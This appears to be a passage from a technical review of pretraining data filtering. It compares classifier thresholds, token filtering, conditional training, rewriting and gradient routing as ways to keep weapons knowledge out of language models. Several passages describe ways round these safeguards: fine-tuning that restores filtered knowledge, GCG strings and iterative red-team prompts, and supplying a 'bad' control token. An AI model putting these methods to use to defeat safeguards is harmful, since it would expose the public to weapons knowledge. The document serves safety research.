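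A harmful share of 0.5% is realistic for a narrow subject. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026) measured the shares of three harmless subjects in a pretraining mixture and found 0.53% for astronomy, 0.22% for the programming language Rust and 0.15% for Chinese text. If only 0.15% of the documents in the example were harmful, precision at the low threshold would fall to 6%, and the filter would remove 40 harmless documents for each extra harmful one.

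### Why the last few documents matter

The harm a missed document does in training depends on how many others the filter misses, though so far we have treated every miss as equally harmful. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish, filtering out the Spanish but deliberately letting some through. The models' loss on Spanish dropped quickly when even a few Spanish stories escaped the filter.

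Marosi and Antal found a formula that describes this effect in chess models. They wanted to withhold one skill, getting the king out of check, so they left the games intact but trained on only a fraction $f$ of the replies to check. They measured the skill by the odds that a model would choose a legal escape over a move that left the king under attack. Compared with an equally advanced model trained on all the replies, the odds shrank by a factor of

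$$\frac{f+\tau}{1+\tau}.$$

Here $\tau$ is how much the rest of the data teaches the skill, relative to what the skill's own examples add. It fell from about 0.15 in weak models to about 0.015 as the models improved.

If dangerous knowledge behaved in the same way, the formula would show how much each gain in recall is worth:

| Harmful text left in | Odds remaining, weak model ($\tau = 0.15$) | Odds remaining, strong model ($\tau = 0.015$) |
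|---:|---:|---:|
| 40% | 48% | 41% |
| 10% | 22% | 11% |
| 1% | 14% | 2.5% |
| None | 13% | 1.5% |

For the strong model, raising recall from 90% to 99% cuts the odds by more than three quarters, a larger proportional cut than raising it from 60% to 90%. For the weak model, the same increase from 90% to 99% cuts the odds by only about a third, because the model can already learn much of the skill from harmless text. High recall therefore helps more in models that can learn little of the subject from other text, and past a certain point further removals have almost no effect.

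The formula worked without fitting for this chess skill and for knowledge of capital cities in a 7-billion-parameter model. Other skills needed fitted values, and nobody has tested the formula on weapons knowledge. Removing whole games that contained a check had 78% to 87% of the effect of withholding the same share of replies, so document filters seem to follow a similar pattern.

A developer can also try to lower $\tau$ by removing related subjects. Shilov and colleagues tried this on a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. One filter removed only biology articles, and a stricter one also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Relearning biology took 85 million tokens of biology text with the first filter and 92 million with the stricter one, a small increase given the loss of three more subjects.

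### Putting a cheap filter first

A cheap first stage, like the keyword list that O'Brien and colleagues put before their classifier, saves compute but also misses some harmful text.

In the million-document example, suppose a keyword list flags 100,000 documents for the classifier, including 4,900 of the 5,000 harmful ones. If checking a document against the list takes a hundredth of the compute of classifying it, the two stages together take 11% of the compute of classifying everything. With the original compute budget, the developer could instead classify the flagged documents with a model that uses about ten times as much compute per document.

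The price is 100 harmful documents that the classifier never sees. If the classifier catches 90% of the other 4,900, it removes 4,410, and overall recall is

$$0.98 \times 0.90 = 0.882.$$

That leaves 590 harmful documents in the corpus instead of 500. The multiplication is valid only if the two stages make unrelated mistakes. If the classifier would have missed all 100 of those documents anyway, the keyword list lets no extra harmful documents through. A badly written page with no technical terms, for example, might escape both. Still, overall recall can't exceed the recall of the first stage. If the keyword list finds only 80% of harmful documents, the whole filter can find at most 80%, however good the classifier is, so the first stage needs a low threshold.

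The number of harmless documents the two stages remove is harder to predict. The keyword list sends 95,100 harmless documents to the classifier, which would wrongly remove 1,902 of them if its false positive rate on them were 2%. The rate is likely to be higher, because these documents share vocabulary with the harmful ones and the classifier probably makes most of its mistakes on them. If all 19,900 harmless documents the classifier would flag on its own contain listed words, the two stages would still remove all of them.

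The first stage also changes the mix of documents that reach the classifier. Nearly 5% of them are harmful, compared with 0.5% of the corpus, so the developer should calibrate the classifier on documents that the keyword list has selected.

### How developers choose a threshold

Few filtering studies state what a miss or a wrong removal costs. Many choose the threshold with the highest F1, the combined measure of precision and recall. This implies a ratio of costs too, as Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, showed. F1 can be written as

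$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{harmful documents flagged}}{\text{all documents flagged} + \text{all harmful documents}}.$$

Flagging one more document that has probability $p$ of being harmful adds $2p$ on average to the numerator of F1 and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 only if $2p$ is greater than the current F1, so the best threshold is half the best F1. *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) reaches the same result with calculus.

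A calibrated judge with a best F1 of 0.8 therefore gets a threshold of 0.4, which is right under the cost rule if a miss is 1.5 times as bad as a wrong removal. For a judge with a best F1 of 0.2, the threshold is 0.1 and the implied ratio is 9. The implied ratio thus depends on how good the judge is, not on how dangerous the text is. In the million-document example, F1 is 0.60 at the high threshold and 0.31 at the low one, so a developer who went by F1 would choose the high threshold and leave 2,000 harmful documents in the corpus. F1 is therefore a poor way to choose a threshold for weapons text, though it is a reasonable way to compare judges.

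A developer can instead set a target for recall. *DETER* used a medical classifier to remove medical documents from pretraining, where misses matter most. It also used the classifier to pick documents for a training step that makes the model worse at predicting them. This second use needed a different threshold, one that favored precision, because wrongly including a harmless document would damage useful knowledge.

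| Threshold chosen for | Recall | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|
| Highest F1 | 85% | about 72% |
| Removing text from pretraining | 99% | 45% |
| Picking text to train against | 51% | 94% |

The precision at the highest F1 can be calculated from the reported recall and an F1 of 0.78. By the same calculation, raising recall from 85% to 99% removes about six harmless documents for each additional medical one.

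A recall target is useful only if recall can be estimated accurately, which requires sampling documents from the whole corpus, including those the judge kept. If 0.5% of documents are harmful, a random sample of 10,000 will contain about 50 harmful ones, so an estimated recall of 90% would have a standard error of about four percentage points.

Removing a fixed share of the corpus, such as the highest-scoring 2%, avoids the need for calibrated scores and makes the loss of data predictable. But the share doesn't adapt to the amount of harmful text. If 5% of a specialist corpus is harmful, removing 2% must leave most of the harmful text behind. Fixed shares are common in quality filtering, where developers use a judge to find the best text. *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection* (2025) compared keeping the top 10%, 15% and 20% of documents and found that the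 best share depended on the examples used to train the judge.

The most direct method is to train small models on data filtered at several thresholds and compare what they learn. *Using Scaling Laws for Data Source Utility Estimation in Domain-Specific Pre-Training* (2025) did this with a judge that picks out good medical text, trying thresholds from 2 to 5 in steps of 0.5. A threshold of 2.5 worked best. Keeping only the top-scoring documents did worse, apparently because they were too alike. Training these models takes far more compute than checking the judge on a validation set, but it also measures effects that counting the judge's errors would miss, such as a loss of variety in the data.

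Evidence is mixed on whether a threshold that works for small models also suits large ones. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) trained models of several sizes on different shares of top-quality text and found no clear trend in the best share as compute grew. Marosi and Antal's results are more encouraging for filters that withhold a skill. They measured how much withholding training examples delayed learning in models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters, and predicted the delay in 7-billion-parameter models quite accurately.

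The harm from a wrong removal may change with scale, though. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared a 670-million-token sample of the web with five filtered versions. Small models learned more from filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered sample when trained for long enough. The paper estimates that the same would hold for a 240-trillion-token crawl at about $10^{30}$ computing operations. Text that looks worthless in a small test may therefore be useful to a large model. But these filters removed between half and 98% of the data, and a safety filter that removes 2% risks losing much less useful text.

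### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A document-level filter keeps or removes each document whole, even when most of its text is harmless. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* measured this problem using medical text as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In a corpus of educational web pages, 77% of documents had at least one medical token, but only 37% were more than a tenth medical. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents, and only half of the tokens in them were medical. A document filter therefore removes a lot of non-medical text and still leaves many short medical passages.

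Rathi and Radford chose medicine as the forget domain, the knowledge to keep out, because they lacked the resources to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. The retain domain was everything else, and they watched biology most closely because it overlaps with medicine. They pretrained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

Labelling single tokens was the hard part, since nobody has a large collection of text marked up word by word. The labels came from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into thousands of features that each respond to a fairly specific theme. Claude models described the features of Google's Gemma 2 9B and picked out about 600 medical ones. A token counted as medical if at least two of these features were unusually active. The label then spread to neighbouring tokens with some medical activation, so that it covered all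 of "insert the catheter", not just "catheter".

The small classifier trained on these labels reads text in both directions, because only context shows whether "virus" is a medical or a computing term. It reached an F1 of 0.89 on web text, compared with 0.81 for a larger general-purpose model.

They tried two ways of filtering a flagged token. *Masking* keeps the token as context for later words but excludes the model's prediction of it from the training loss. *Removal* also replaces the token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it. Removal makes sentences harder to follow but gives the model less chance to learn about medicine from context.

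To compare token and document filtering fairly, one study varied both thresholds so that each method filtered between 3% and 50% of all tokens, then trained 521-million-parameter models on the filtered data. For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering caused less loss of biology knowledge than document filtering.

The effect of filtering grew with model size. Rathi and Radford expressed it as a *compute slowdown*, $C_f/C_u$, where $C_f$ is the compute used to train the filtered model and $C_u$ is the compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical text. At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30 for document filtering and more than 7,000 for token removal.

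These ratios are easier to picture as model sizes. Rathi and Radford gave larger models proportionally more text, so compute grew roughly with the square of the number of parameters. At a slowdown of 30, the largest model predicts medical text about as well as a 330-million-parameter model trained on unfiltered data. At a slowdown of 7,000, it matches one with about 22 million parameters. That is smaller than any model in the main comparison, so 7,000 is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. The formula from the chess models gives a possible explanation for why the slowdown grows with model size. As models improve, $\tau$ falls, and missing examples leave a wider gap.

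The two kinds of filtering differed less on tests. Both brought the largest models close to chance on two medical exams, though token filtering lowered scores further on one of them and on the medical questions in MMLU. Token filtering also slightly lowered biology scores but had no visible effect on other subjects. The gap was clearer when models wrote their own answers to health questions. After token filtering, answers were correct at most a tenth as often as those of the unfiltered model. When asked how adults get botulism, the document-filtered model mentioned contaminated food, while a model trained with masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

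#### Bad labels and lower thresholds

Rathi and Radford also found that a lower threshold could compensate for an imperfect classifier. A low threshold removes nearly all of the medical text but only part of the rest, and a large enough model can still learn the other subjects from what remains. However, lowering the threshold made models of any given size perform worse on everything. A developer with plenty of data and compute can therefore use a less accurate classifier than one with little of either.

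Training the token classifier on coarse labels, with every token given the label of its whole sentence or document, made the filter only slightly worse. This is useful for subjects where no sparse autoencoder has suitable features. Timing mattered more than label detail, as starting the filter 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective.

#### Refusals and fine-tuning attacks

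A model that knows nothing about a subject might also fail to recognise questions it should refuse. To test this, Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. Masking gave slightly fewer refusals than no filtering. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

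They suggest that after token filtering, a model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. In line with this, models trained on filtered tokens were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer could probably teach such a model to refuse all questions about a filtered field, but not to refuse some and answer others.

Finally, they fine-tuned the models on medical articles and counted how many tokens it took to match the unfiltered model. They compared the results with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's activations on the unwanted subject. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, while undoing masking took 3 times as many and undoing token removal took 13 times as many.

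By those figures, token removal was almost nine times ahead of document filtering, but *DETER* later found a smaller lead. In its tests on models with up to 1 billion parameters, undoing token removal took only 1.3 to 2.2 times as much fine-tuning as undoing document filtering. The models were smaller and the training method was different, but the threshold may also explain part of the gap between the two results. Rathi and Radford set their document filter's threshold for the highest F1, while the document filter in *DETER* removed a fifth of all tokens to reach 99% recall. A low threshold may thus give document filtering some of the advantage of token filtering, but it also removes more harmless text.

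## Should flagged text be removed, marked or rewritten?

Removing flagged text, by the document or by the token, stops the model from learning anything from it. Marking or rewriting the text keeps some of its content and tries to change what the model does with it. If the aim is a politer model, knowing what an insult looks like does little harm. Marking achieves much less when the model must be unable to help anyone make a nerve agent, because it still learns the recipe from the marked text.

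### Five ways to use a score

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) compared removing text, marking it and three other ways to use a score during pretraining, but did not test rewriting. They expected that filtering out all undesirable text would reduce a model's abilities too much, so they looked for ways to let it learn from bad text without imitating it.

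They split each document $x$ into segments $x^1,\dots,x^n$ (sentences, or lines of code), and a scorer gave each segment a number $R(x^i)$, with higher scores for better text. Ordinary pretraining adjusts the model to maximise the log probability of every document,

$$\log\pi(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\pi(x^i\mid x^{<i}),$$

where $\pi(x^i\mid x^{<i})$ is the probability the model gives to a segment after reading all the earlier ones. Korbak and colleagues tried several changes to this objective.

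Filtering keeps the objective for documents with an average score above a threshold $t$ and ignores the rest:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{filter}}(x)=\begin{cases}\log\pi(x) & \text{if } \frac{1}{n}\sum_i R(x^i)>t,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Conditional training keeps every document but puts a control token $c^i$ in front of each segment, "good" if the segment's score reaches the threshold and "bad" if it doesn't:

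$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cond}}(x)=\log\pi(c^1,x^1,\dots,c^n,x^n).$$

When someone uses the finished model, the software starts the text with the "good" token. Tagging single segments worked much better than tagging whole documents.

Unlikelihood training rewards the model for predicting good segments and penalises it for predicting the tokens of bad ones, with a constant $\alpha$ that sets the strength of the penalty:

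$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}}(x)=\sum_{R(x^i)>t}\log\pi(x^i\mid x^{<i})+\alpha\sum_{R(x^i)\le t}\sum_j\log\big(1-\pi(x^i_j\mid x^{<i},x^i_{<j})\big).$$

Reward-weighted regression has no threshold and gives better segments more weight:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RWR}}(x)=\sum_i e^{R(x^i)/\beta}\,\log\pi(x^i\mid x^{<i}).$$

Here $\beta$ controls how sharply the weight falls with the score. A fifth method, advantage-weighted regression, first subtracts the score that the model predicts at each token.

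### What the comparison found

Korbak and colleagues' models were small even for 2023, with 124 million parameters and 3.32 billion tokens of training text. They trained separate models to avoid toxic language, avoid personal data, and write Python code that follows the PEP 8 style guide. Only the toxicity scorer, Detoxify, was a learned classifier of whole sentences. They detected personal data with a program that combines search patterns with a model that recognises names, and scored code with an ordinary style checker. Most of the evidence about learned scorers therefore comes from the toxicity task.

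On the toxicity task, each model wrote 4,096 short texts without a prompt, and Detoxify estimated the probability that each text was toxic. Conditional training lowered the average probability from 0.0141 to 0.0011, a factor of about 13. Filtering came first or second on all three tasks and beat conditional training on code style. Reward-weighted regression barely helped. For toxicity it used $\beta=1$ and scores between −1 and 0, so a sentence scored as certainly toxic kept 37% of the weight of a clean one, which probably explains much of the failure.

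The researchers measured ability by testing how well each model predicted text written by GPT-3, a far larger model. By this measure, filtering reduced ability more than any other method on the personal data and code tasks. Repetition may explain part of the loss, because models trained on filtered data had to read the surviving documents several times to reach the same number of training tokens. The measure also favours models trained the way GPT-3 was. On HumanEval, a test of working code, filtering was the only method that matched ordinary pretraining when models had 100 attempts at each problem. Conditional training did worse on HumanEval, though it roughly matched ordinary pretraining on language tests.

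Korbak and colleagues then attacked the models with prompts meant to provoke bad output. OpenAI's InstructGPT wrote the prompts over ten rounds, using the most successful earlier ones as examples. Conditional training stayed up to ten times better than ordinary pretraining on toxicity and personal data. But all the models' scores kept getting worse with each round, without levelling off, so an attacker who continued past ten rounds would presumably have got further.

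Starting conditional training earlier also reduced the amount of personal data the model wrote. When the researchers pretrained a model in the ordinary way and switched to conditional training for the last tenth of the tokens, it wrote 0.0023 items per character. Switching halfway gave 0.0018, and conditional training from the start gave 0.0013.

The main weakness of these results is that the same scorers were used for training and evaluation. A model that had learned to write the kinds of toxic text that Detoxify misses would score as well as one that had stopped producing toxic text. An independent judge or human readers would have been a better test.

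### Marked text still teaches its content

A model trained with control tokens learns to write both kinds of text, and the token selects which kind it writes. Korbak and colleagues found in 2023 that such models did about as well as ordinary ones when fine-tuned for other language tasks, which suggests that they had learned from all of the text. This is useful when the aim is to shape behaviour, but it is a serious flaw when the aim is to keep out dangerous knowledge, since anyone who runs an open-weight model can supply the "bad" token. The models in that study did tend to write toxic text when given it. A developer could delete the token before release, but the knowledge would still be in the parameters, and a little fine-tuning might well recover it.

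Wrongly marking a harmless document does less damage than wrongly removing it, so the threshold for marking can be lower. If keeping a harmful document is 50 times as bad as removing a harmless one, a document should be removed when the probability that it is harmful exceeds about 2%. If marking a harmless document does a tenth as much damage as removing it, and marking deals with harmful text equally well, the ratio rises from 50 to 500 and the threshold falls to about 0.2%.

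A developer can set the threshold for marking text too strictly. Korbak and colleagues gave the "good" token only to sentences that Detoxify scored below about 0.06% probability of toxicity, and only around 5% of sentences qualified. The "bad" token therefore covered much ordinary text and was a poor signal of harm. This matters less if the developer uses only the "good" token, but the model then learns to imitate the mildest 5% of web text, which may leave out subjects that users need.

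### Rewriting flagged pages

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) combined several treatments in a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They first had GPT-4o-mini score a sample of web pages for harm from 0 to 5 and give a short reason for each score. They then scored the rest with two cheaper models, using both the language model Qwen 2.5 7B with the same prompt and a small classifier trained on the sample.

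Maini and colleagues gave each page the higher of the two scores because they wanted high recall. If each judge misses a fifth of harmful pages and their mistakes are independent, together they miss only 4%. But if each wrongly flags 2% of harmless pages, together they wrongly flag almost 4%. The gain in recall is probably smaller in practice, because both judges follow GPT-4o-mini's scoring rules and are likely to miss some of the same pages.

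What happened to a page depended on its score:

- For scores from 1 to 3, Llama 3.1 8B rewrote the page to keep its information and explain the risks. It used twelve formats, such as podcasts and classroom lectures, and each sentence had to be safe to read by itself.
- For scores of 4 and 5, a language model turned the page into a conversation in which someone makes a harmful request and the other speaker politely refuses.
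- Llama also turned these refusals into articles about the ethics of the request, which the researchers call moral education.
- In text flagged as unsafe, the researchers inserted a harm tag at random positions, at a rate of 5% of the text's length.

Unlike the tokens in conditional training, the harm tag is used to screen text as the model generates it. A procedure called SafeBeam drafts several continuations at once, checks how likely the model is to produce the harm tag next in each, and at every step discards the half where the tag is more likely.

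Maini and colleagues measured the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests a model complies with. After fine-tuning that included refusals, all the models had rates near zero. The researchers then fine-tuned them on grade-school maths problems, which are harmless but known to weaken refusals, and tested them again. Each row from the third onwards adds something to the row above.

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after maths fine-tuning |
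|---|---:|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a harm score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals | 25.1% |
| Plus moral education | 20.0% |
| Plus harm tags | about 8% |

Filtering alone made the model more compliant. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model doesn't learn how to respond to unsafe text if it has never seen any, which fits other evidence that some toxic text helps later training. But the filter covered every kind of harm and dropped pages with even the mildest harm score, so the result is weak evidence about a narrow filter for weapons text.

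It is also hard to tell how much each addition helped, because its effect may depend on the ones before it. The refusal data closely resembles the test, in which the model should refuse harmful requests, so a large gain from it isn't surprising. The tagged models were also fine-tuned differently, because Maini and colleagues added tags to some of the fine-tuning examples. But a model trained with tags only during fine-tuning had a rate of about 30%, so those tags were not enough by themselves.

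None of these rates measures what a model knows. A model this small may agree to help with a weapon and then give useless instructions, and a larger model may refuse even though it knows exactly how to build one. The rewriting was meant to preserve information, so it's a poor choice for text that is dangerous because of the information it contains.

For other text, how much information survives depends on the rewriter. In one of the paper's examples, a web page describes a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, and notes that such postcards were popular souvenirs. The rewriter turned this into a conversation between a child and a parent about racism. The excerpt shown treats the subject with care but omits the year, the town and the trade in souvenirs. Someone who wanted a model to know American history might reasonably prefer the original with a warning.

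Rewriting also depends on an accurate classifier. In the audit by Minder and colleagues, most of the pages with the top score from this project's classifier were benign, and some were chemical safety data sheets. This recipe would turn such pages into refusals, which could teach a model to refuse harmless questions about chemicals, whereas a filter would only remove the pages. Maini and colleagues found no increase in refusals on 300 harmless requests that sounded harmful, so the damage may be small, but those requests weren't chosen to match the classifier's typical mistakes.

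### When to begin

Sam and colleagues, from the same research group, later tested when in pretraining these treatments should start. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and introduced the rewritten pages, refusals and tags at the beginning, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. Until then, the models read only text that the judges had rated safe.

The best time to start the treatments depended on how the finished model generated its answers. With ordinary sampling, models were safest when the treatments began after 20% or 60% of the training tokens. After the maths fine-tuning, 20% was best. With SafeBeam, starting immediately was best, probably because SafeBeam relies on the model's ability to predict the harm tag and an early start gives the model the most practice. Sam and colleagues also found that a simple classifier separated safe from unsafe text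 more cleanly when it used the internal activations of models that had seen the tags from the start.

The results differed under a stronger attack, GCG, an algorithm that searches for a string of characters that, when added to a request, makes a model comply. Models using SafeBeam resisted these strings better if the treatments had begun after 20% or 60% of pre-training. With ordinary sampling, the timing made no noticeable difference. No single start time is therefore best against every threat.

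The effect on knowledge was clearer. The average covers seven tests, and TriviaQA is the one that most directly tests memory for facts.

| Treatments begin after | Average accuracy | TriviaQA |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0% of tokens | 37.2% | 12.7% |
| 20% | 36.7% | 10.0% |
| 60% | 35.6% | 5.8% |
| Never (safe text only) | 36.1% | 6.0% |

The model trained on rewritten pages from the start answered about twice as many trivia questions as the one trained only on safe text. This may be because flagged pages contain many ordinary facts, and rewriting keeps enough of them to help. Sam and colleagues favour another explanation, that tidy synthetic text is easier to learn from. Starting earlier also means using more synthetic text in total, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of timing from that of amount. However, safety didn't rise steadily with the amount, which suggests that timing has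 some effect of its own.

The evidence suggests that filtering to remove knowledge works best from the start of pre-training. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, a filter introduced later worked far less well because the model had already trained on much of the medical text it was meant to avoid.

### Storing flagged knowledge where it can be deleted

There is a fourth option, which lets the model learn from flagged text but confines the learning to parameters that the developer can later delete. The technique is called *gradient routing*. For every training example, the software computes a gradient, which describes how a small change in each parameter would change the loss. Ordinary training then adjusts all the parameters. In the simplest form of routing, each parameter $\theta_k$ also has a switch $m_k(x)$ that depends on the example's label:

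$$\theta_k \leftarrow \theta_k-\eta\,m_k(x)\,\frac{\partial \ell(x)}{\partial\theta_k},$$

where $\ell$ is the loss and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. For flagged text, the switch is 1 in a small reserved part of the network and 0 everywhere else. Token masking, by comparison, stops every parameter from learning to predict a flagged token.

In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) trained a 28-million-parameter model on children's stories, aiming to make it forget those that mention forests, trees or woodland. They routed the learning from selected words in those stories into extra neurons, deleted these neurons after training, and then briefly trained the model on other stories to repair the damage. When every forest story was labelled, filtering was the most robust method. When some were unlabelled, routing removed more than filtering did, but the model also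 got worse at the other stories.

The method can also remove what a model learned from unlabelled text, which Cloud and colleagues explain by *absorption*. Training on the labelled stories first builds features for forests in the reserved neurons. When an unlabelled forest story comes along, these neurons are active and already help to predict it, so the remaining error is smaller and the rest of the network learns less about forests. In a separate experiment, they routed only the word "California" to a single dimension of a model's activations, and that dimension also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento.

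In an early version, Cloud and colleagues used 20 words, such as "virus" and "genome", to confine virology to a reserved part of a 700-million-parameter model. Deleting that part raised the loss on ordinary web text even more than on virology text. After a short repair and an attempt to retrain the virology, compared with before the deletion, the loss was still 0.18 higher on virology text but only 0.03 higher on web text.

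#### How many missed labels can routing tolerate?

Shilov and colleagues improved the method by sorting text into three groups. Text that the judge confidently flags can change only the reserved parameters. Text with an uncertain rating trains the whole network. For some of the text confidently rated harmless, they switch off the reserved parameters so the model learns to work without them.

They measured how much knowledge escapes into the permanent parameters with a figure they call *leakage*. In their experiment with English and Spanish stories, they hid the labels of a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had read all the English and just 965,000 tokens of Spanish, so

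$$\text{leakage}=\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.7\%.$$

A filter has a leakage of 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses. To do as well as routing did here, a filter would have needed a recall of nearly 99.9%, but the labels' recall was only 80%. With routing, leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. If that trend continued, less accurate judges would be enough for routing in larger models, although filtering may need more accurate ones.

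The test on Wikipedia was more realistic, because the labels came from Wikipedia's own topic classifier and had natural mistakes. The model with routing was worse at biology than either of the filtered models. Shilov and colleagues estimate that routing needs about 5% or 6% more compute to reach the same general ability. The routed model needed as much text to relearn biology as the strictly filtered model, and slightly more than the weakly filtered one, which had only biology articles removed from its training data. Part of that small lead over the weak filter may exist because the routed model was worse in general. In the later stages of relearning, its progress matched that of a weakly filtered model whose training the researchers had stopped early to make the two equally capable.

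*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest pretraining experiments. Its method, GRAM, gives each sensitive subject its own removable module. The four subjects tested were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. A developer can switch each module on or off, so one training run yields 16 versions of the model. A vetted virology laboratory could have the virology module while the public version lacks it. With complete labels, GRAM closely matched models trained separately on filtered data, at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

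Roland and colleagues then removed half of the labels from the data for an 800-million-parameter model. They measured forgetting by finding the point in an ordinary model's training when it predicted the forgotten subjects equally well, so an earlier point means more forgetting. That point was 85% of the way through training for filtering and 60% for GRAM. GRAM did much better, but its model still kept considerable ability to predict these subjects. Some of that ability is probably general English, which helps a model predict virology papers even if it knows no virology.

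When these three studies deliberately hid labels, they did so more or less at random. This is the easiest case for absorption, because the unlabelled examples look just like the labelled ones. A real judge tends to miss particular kinds of text. If it catches journal articles about a pathogen but misses forum posts in slang, the reserved parameters may never become useful for predicting the slang, and the permanent ones would have to learn it. The Wikipedia experiment partly addresses this worry. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) addresses it more directly, using monitors with systematic blind spots and models of up to 32 billion parameters. But it adds removable parts to models that have already finished pretraining, and it targets unwanted behaviour, so a pretraining judge with blind spots still needs testing.

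There is also disagreement about whether routing keeps knowledge in the parameters reserved for it. Nardo's *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* argues for routing, but a commenter on the post expects much of the learning to reach earlier layers through the gradients, and gives a 63% chance that the rest of the network would still learn the bad behaviour significantly better than with filtering. The objection applies most clearly to the 2024 method, which restricted learning in only some of the layers. Shilov and colleagues block flagged text from updating any parameters outside the reserved ones, so only unflagged text can leak knowledge into the rest of the network. GRAM is less strict. In its 800-million-parameter experiments, flagged text also updated the shared parameters about half of the time, and the method still came close to filtering.

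Routing carries a security risk that filtering doesn't, because the developer keeps a complete model containing the dangerous knowledge, and a thief who copied it would get everything. Both methods are hard to use on subjects that overlap heavily with harmless ones. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes GRAM as preliminary research. The company has not used it in any production Claude model and isn't sure that it ever will.

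## Does filtering keep dangerous knowledge out of a model for good?

A model can't repeat what it never learned, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it on the missing text or paste the text into a prompt. A safeguard's *tamper resistance* is the amount of further training needed to undo the safeguard. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues measured the tamper resistance of filtering, with larger models and much longer attacks than earlier studies had used.

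### Keywords did most of the filtering

The aim was to keep out proxy knowledge for biological weapons. To build the keyword list, the researchers used Llama 3.3 70B to extract technical terms from 15,231 papers that experts had marked as containing such knowledge, and then to check whether each term on its own pointed to biological risk. They kept a term only if the marked papers accounted for at least 40% of its uses. The final list has 6,178 terms, including "filoviruses", "viral evolution" and "microcephaly".

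Documents with fewer than two of these terms went straight into the training data. They made up 91.58% of the web documents and 90.64% of those in the annealing stage. The learned judge was ModernBERT-Large, a small language model fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents. It could then review the rest using less than 1% of the training compute.

The judge flagged every document it scored above 0.0105. If its scores were accurate probabilities, that threshold would suit a developer who thinks missing a dangerous document is about 94 times as bad as removing a harmless one. O'Brien and colleagues give no such ratio and report only that the threshold removed about 5% of the annealing documents.

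The two filters in the main experiments made little use of the judge. In both stages, the strong filter removed every document with two or more listed terms, without using the judge. The weak filter applied the same rule to the 500 billion tokens of web text and used the judge only for the final 50 billion tokens. In that final stage, the judge restored nearly half of the documents flagged by keyword, which lowered the share removed from 9.36% to 4.96%.

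Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, which took about five days on 128 Nvidia H100 chips. For two further models, which appear only in an appendix, the judge also reviewed the web text. The table's two middle columns measure proxy knowledge, for which random guessing scores 25%. MMLU is a broad exam of general knowledge.

| Filter on web text | Filter on annealing text | Multiple choice | Options hidden | MMLU |
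|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Keywords | Keywords | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Keywords | Keywords and judge | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Keywords and judge | Keywords and judge | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |
| Keywords and judge | Keywords | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% |

All four filters clearly reduced proxy knowledge, but the differences between them are too small to rank them. Random variation in which questions were chosen gives each score a standard error of about 1.6 points on the multiple-choice test (868 questions) and 1.3 points on the test with hidden options (1,076 questions).

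The judge could only restore documents that the keywords had caught, so it couldn't remove more knowledge from these models. Its possible benefit is in preserving harmless knowledge. Models scored about one point higher on MMLU, on average, when the judge reviewed the annealing text. But the two models that had this review differ by almost as much, and the one that kept more web text scored lower. There was also only one training run per filter, so the gain is weak evidence that the judge helped.

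A better test of the judge would be a filter that removes far less text. O'Brien and colleagues trained a model on data filtered this way, with the judge's threshold at 0.5, which cut the share of web documents removed from 8.42% to 0.94%. They released the model but didn't report its scores. *Deep Ignorance* is therefore good evidence that removing a lot of biology text works, but much weaker evidence that a learned judge can get the same result while removing less. At the threshold they did test, the judge still flagged for removal a news report about oil prices that mentioned the Omicron variant of Covid.

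### A benchmark that rewards guessing

The scores for proxy knowledge come from WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions. It is a *proxy benchmark*, meaning that the questions are harmless in themselves, but people who can answer them are more likely to know the dangerous material. Someone who knows no biology would score 46% by always picking the longest answer, which is a serious flaw when the benchmark is used to evaluate filtering.

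To find out how many questions could be answered from the options alone, the researchers showed three language models only the four options for each question. The models scored between 50% and 55%. All three guessed the right answer to 405 of the questions, and removing those left the 868 questions in the multiple-choice column above.

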